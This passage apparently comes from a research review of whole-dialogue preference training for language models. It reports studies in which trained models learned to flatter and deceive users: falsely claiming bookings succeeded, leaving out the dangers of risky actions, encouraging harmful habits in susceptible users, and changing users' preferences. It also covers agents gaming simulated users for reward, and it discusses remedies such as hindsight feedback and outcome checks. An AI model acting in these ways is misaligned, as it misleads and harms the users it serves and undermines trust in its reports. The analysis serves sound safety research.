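Extra data could explain much of the CollabLLM result. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies in the first set of training conversations, so the small Llama learned from a much stronger model. The original Llama in the human test did not. The training also included document editing, which is close to what the participants did. In the social role-play study, DPO and segment-level DPO learned from the same pairs, but DPO used only one turn of each. Giving DPO more pairs might have closed part of the gap. REFUEL's lead over offline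 training can't come from a larger dataset, since the offline version had 205,000 training examples and REFUEL had about 64,000 per round.

Look-ahead in the counselling study required far more computation. With two possible replies per turn, a dialogue with ten assistant turns requires 130 generated messages with look-ahead and 30 without. The same computation could have produced about four times as many dialogues without look-ahead, and nobody knows which would have worked better. The difference is much smaller for REFUEL, which generates an average of five assistant replies per training pair, compared with four for on-policy REBEL. REFUEL was already ahead after its first round, at 56.3%.

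Longer answers are a possible explanation in the social role-play study, where every kind of preference training made the agents write more. Ma and colleagues argue that persuasion and negotiation need more words. When they stopped conversations after ten of the agent's turns to compare methods at similar lengths, segment-level DPO still beat the other multi-turn methods, but this doesn't settle the comparison with single-turn DPO.

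Length seems a less likely explanation in other experiments. Counselling sessions became shorter, from 43.7 turns with the starting model to 34.4 with the best look-ahead model, and CollabLLM's simulated conversations also used fewer words. Gao and colleagues describe REFUEL's replies as the most concise in their examples, but concise replies can still be wrong. In their maths example, the task is to find the smallest number of square tiles that cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. REFUEL's model misreads the second length as 877 cm and answers 933. The correct answer is 13,431 if the tiles have to fit exactly, but the simulated user asks about other tile sizes without objecting.

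The most common problem is that the same AI model supplied the preferences and judged the results, as happened in the tutoring, role-play and counselling studies. A method that learns more efficiently from this model's labels will then score higher, even where the model's preferences differ from people's. Shani and colleagues say openly that they aimed to match Gemini's preferences.

MTPO-τ beat single-turn training 72% or 95% of the time, depending on the size of the model, when Gemini judged, but only 65% of the time when Flan-T5 judged. Some of this difference may reflect shared preferences, but Flan-T5 is also a weaker judge, and random errors would pull its results towards 50%. REFUEL's results are less exposed to this problem because ArmoRM gave the rewards and GPT-4 judged the dialogues. REFUEL also has the most careful baselines, and it found a gain of only 2.4 points from long-term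 rewards.

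## When training rewards influence over the user

Training on whole dialogues credits a reply for what the user writes afterwards. A clarifying question earns this credit by getting useful facts from the user. But a reply can also earn it by flattering users, lowering their expectations or talking them out of a difficult request, because these too can make the rest of the dialogue look better.

### Why a pleased user raises the score

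Suppose the user travelling to Lisbon wants to take their mother to the castle. A candid assistant warns that the way up is steep and suggests somewhere else, while a flattering one praises the idea and promises that their mother will love it. By the end of the dialogue, 50% of users who get the candid advice are pleased, compared with 80% of those who get the flattery. A rater compares one dialogue of each kind and prefers the one with the pleased user, picking at random if both users or neither are pleased.

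Only the flattered user is pleased in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of comparisons. The other 60% include 10% where only the candidly advised user is pleased and 50% that are ties. Flattery wins half the ties, so it wins 65% of comparisons overall. If flattery pleases a share *p* of users and candid advice a share *q*, the general formula is

$$P(\text{flattery wins}) = p(1-q) + \tfrac12\big(pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p-q)$$

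Whether the mother can manage the climb appears nowhere in it.

Training can turn this modest advantage into a large increase in flattery. If the reward is 1 when the user is pleased and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. A model that flattered 10% of the time before training would flatter 69% of the time afterwards. Masking the user's words in the loss doesn't prevent this increase.

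The rater in this example is being reasonable. A user's thanks are usually a sign of good help, and someone who doesn't know Lisbon has little other evidence to judge by.

Changing a user's mind isn't wrong in itself either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reserves "manipulation" for influence that exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, and notes that people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. A user who drops the castle from their plans after hearing about the climb has also been influenced. A label based on how pleased the user seems can't distinguish this kind of influence from manipulation, and in this example it favours manipulation.

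Single-turn training can reward flattery too, since people may like a flattering reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a common form of this, in which a model endorses a false belief that the user has revealed, perhaps over several earlier turns. But both replies in a single-turn comparison follow the same history, so the comparison doesn't reward the model for having created the belief. Suppose the assistant says in its first turn that Lisbon's old town is flat, and the user later praises a walking route through it. Whole-dialogue training can reward both the route and the false statement that made it look good, whereas single-turn training can reward only the route.

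### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from ratings that it can raise by giving harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four settings. Another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. They averaged the ratings over each conversation and labeled the top sixteenth desirable and the bottom sixteenth undesirable. They then trained the model on the replies from both groups with KTO and repeated the process with new conversations.

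| Setting | Assistant replies per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 1 | Encourage harmful habits when users wanted approval |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking help after a software error | 2 | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |

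The first two settings used single-response training, so serious harm didn't require training on whole dialogues. In one therapy-like conversation, the trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was "a temporary loan".

The setting with risky actions shows the whole-dialogue incentive most clearly. Users who went ahead with the action had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so persuading them in the first reply could raise the rating of the second. Williams and colleagues built this link into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn to act on such an incentive where one exists, but not how often real conversations contain one.

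In one version of the therapy-like setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while treating the rest appropriately.

A follow-up experiment removed this clue by giving both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded to it. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Telling users apart this way takes the same skill as asking a good clarifying question, since in both cases the model says something, reads the answer and adapts.

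In this study, conversations of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, and the researchers suspect that their algorithm wasn't good enough to exploit the longer conversations.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in models that wrote for simulated audiences instead of holding dialogues with individual users. Training for sales success raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

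### Evidence from real users

The best-known real case came from training on single responses. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained the model by giving it a prompt, rating its responses and making the higher-rated ones more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

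OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and changes to memory may also have contributed. Its tests before release didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial in which users seemed to like the model.

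A later experiment gives more direct evidence of how training on people's ratings changes a model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on the ratings of single responses in the PRISM dataset. They then invited 530 of the people who had given those ratings to talk with the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. GPT-5.4 scored the models' behaviour on scales from 1 to 10. Training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences with the user, by 0.63.

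Participants rated whole conversations from 0 to 100 and preferred the trained models. After controlling for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specific, tailored content with a rating 4.88 points higher. Training also made replies 0.46 points more specific, which would account for about 2.2 rating points, while the extra sycophancy would account for about 1.1. People seem to have rewarded useful content more than flattery, but training on these whole-conversation ratings would reinforce both.

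Kirk and colleagues also looked for effects on what users wrote next. A one-point rise in the model's sycophancy was correlated with a rise of only 0.057 points in the user's sycophancy at the next turn. The link from the user's sycophancy to the model's was stronger, at 0.151. When GPT-4o played the users, this second link became negative, meaning that the model grew less sycophantic after a more flattering message. Simulating users this way would give a misleading picture of how flattery builds up in conversation.

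Anthropic has data closer to whole-dialogue labels. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, in which each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the whole conversation. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and these received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

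The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. Conversations in which users visibly adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Conversations scored well below average when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret.

This part of the study is observational, and the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. But they tested a preference model of the kind used in training, which was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 single responses, the share that could disempower the user didn't change substantially.

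### Preferences that the assistant can change

The flattered users discussed so far were mistaken about facts or enjoyed praise. A harder case is an assistant that changes what users want, so that they are sincerely satisfied with a result they would once have rejected. None of the loss functions for whole dialogues has a term for this change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such cases by giving a person different reward functions at different times. In one example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over *H* steps, the total is

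$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Influencing Bob therefore raises the total of his ratings only over three or more steps. A system that considers that many steps makes him a conspiracy theorist, while one that considers only the next step does not influence him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, a system that maximises total reward over a long enough period will cause the change, however much reward it loses at first.

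Looking further ahead can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait, for example, gains a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system prefers it. If a user sees through flattery two messages later, a whole-dialogue judgement can penalise it, unlike a single-turn one. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users come to resent, but it could increase the reward for making lasting changes to what satisfies them.

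It is also unclear which of a person's preferences should count. Users who judge a dialogue at its end use the preferences they have by then, including any that the assistant changed. Carroll and colleagues call this the final-reward objective and consider standard RLHF similar to it. Under this objective, influencing Bob is rewarded even over a single step, because only his preferences after the influence count.

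Using the person's initial preferences has its own problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep reinforcing those beliefs and try to restore them if he starts to doubt. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves it pushes him into a life he turns out to dislike.

The most cautious of the eight objectives compared permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant at all. In Bob's case, this leaves the system with nothing to do. Each of the eight objectives either allows some undesirable influence or risks forbidding too much, even though the analysis assumes the system knows exactly how preferences change.

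### Outside raters and checks on the task

When someone other than the user judges the dialogue, the model has one less opportunity for manipulation. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about an outside rater, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. This protection is weaker in data like Anthropic HH, where the crowdworkers who chatted with the model also chose between its replies.

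An outside rater still sees how the user reacted. In the castle example, suppose the rater recognises and rejects the flattery in a share *v* of comparisons, and otherwise goes by the user's mood. Flattery then wins 65% × (1 − *v*) of the time, which falls to 50% when *v* is 23%. A moderately alert rater would therefore remove flattery's advantage, but raters would find it much harder to notice a missing warning than to notice praise.

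Williams and colleagues tested an automated version of this remedy, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the desirable examples. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four ways they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the manipulative models, so a developer could easily have missed the problem.

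Checking the result of the task avoids relying on anyone's impression. For example, a program can look up whether a booking exists, so a false claim of success earns no reward. This works only for tasks with a checkable result, and the assistant may still influence the user to reach it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents in dialogue with a simulated user and found that they could learn phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the simulated user. Training rewards kept rising while performance on the real task got worse. More varied replies from the simulated user reduced the problem. Agents can also exploit simulators that accept wrong answers.

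### Feedback after the consequences are known

Ratings at the end of a conversation can still come too early, since the traveller may not discover the stairs until the trip. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

In the main task, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. Only the chatbot can see the table of their features. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and compared two interactions. In the ordinary version, it gave its preference straight after the decision. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the product met its requirements. In both versions, the model judged the interaction as a whole, so the experiment isolates the timing of the feedback.

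The researchers then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products. They rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

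| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one served them much worse, so judging the complete conversation would not have revealed the difference. In the castle example, suppose only 30% of flattered users are still pleased after the visit, compared with 60% of those who got candid advice. By the formula, flattery then wins 35% of comparisons instead of 65%.

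For the method to work, the simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant said. If the simulator's prompt includes the assistant's false claim that a television has 8K resolution, and the simulator treats it as true, the claim will still earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. An inaccurate simulator can still distort training, but the assistant can't raise its rating by giving the simulator false information.

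Shopping suits this approach because a product either meets the stated requirement or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulation. Their theory also treats the person's preferences as fixed. If the assistant has changed what someone wants, that person may still approve of the outcome in hindsight, as Bob would.

### Hiding the user's reactions

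A developer could also hide the user's later messages from the judge. The rater in the castle example would then see the praise or the warning but not whether it pleased the user. This removes the direct reward for pleasing the user, but it also removes much of the reason for judging whole dialogues. Without the user's answer about Lisbon and the stairs, the judge sees a question and then a plan for Lisbon, and can't tell whether the plan meets the user's needs. Hiding messages may not conceal the user's mood either, since the assistant can reveal it by writing "I'm so glad you like it!"

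A more selective approach would have another model rewrite the user's messages, keeping the facts and leaving out thanks, praise and complaints. "Brilliant, thank you! It's Lisbon" would become "The destination is Lisbon". The judge could still see what a question had achieved. But some complaints, such as "You forgot the stairs", contain information the judge needs, so the rewriting model would have to decide what counts as a fact.

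Rewriting also can't undo influence on what the user asks for. When the booking assistant talks a user out of a trip, the neutral version of the user's reply is "The user no longer wants to book". A judge may see that as a request the assistant handled well.
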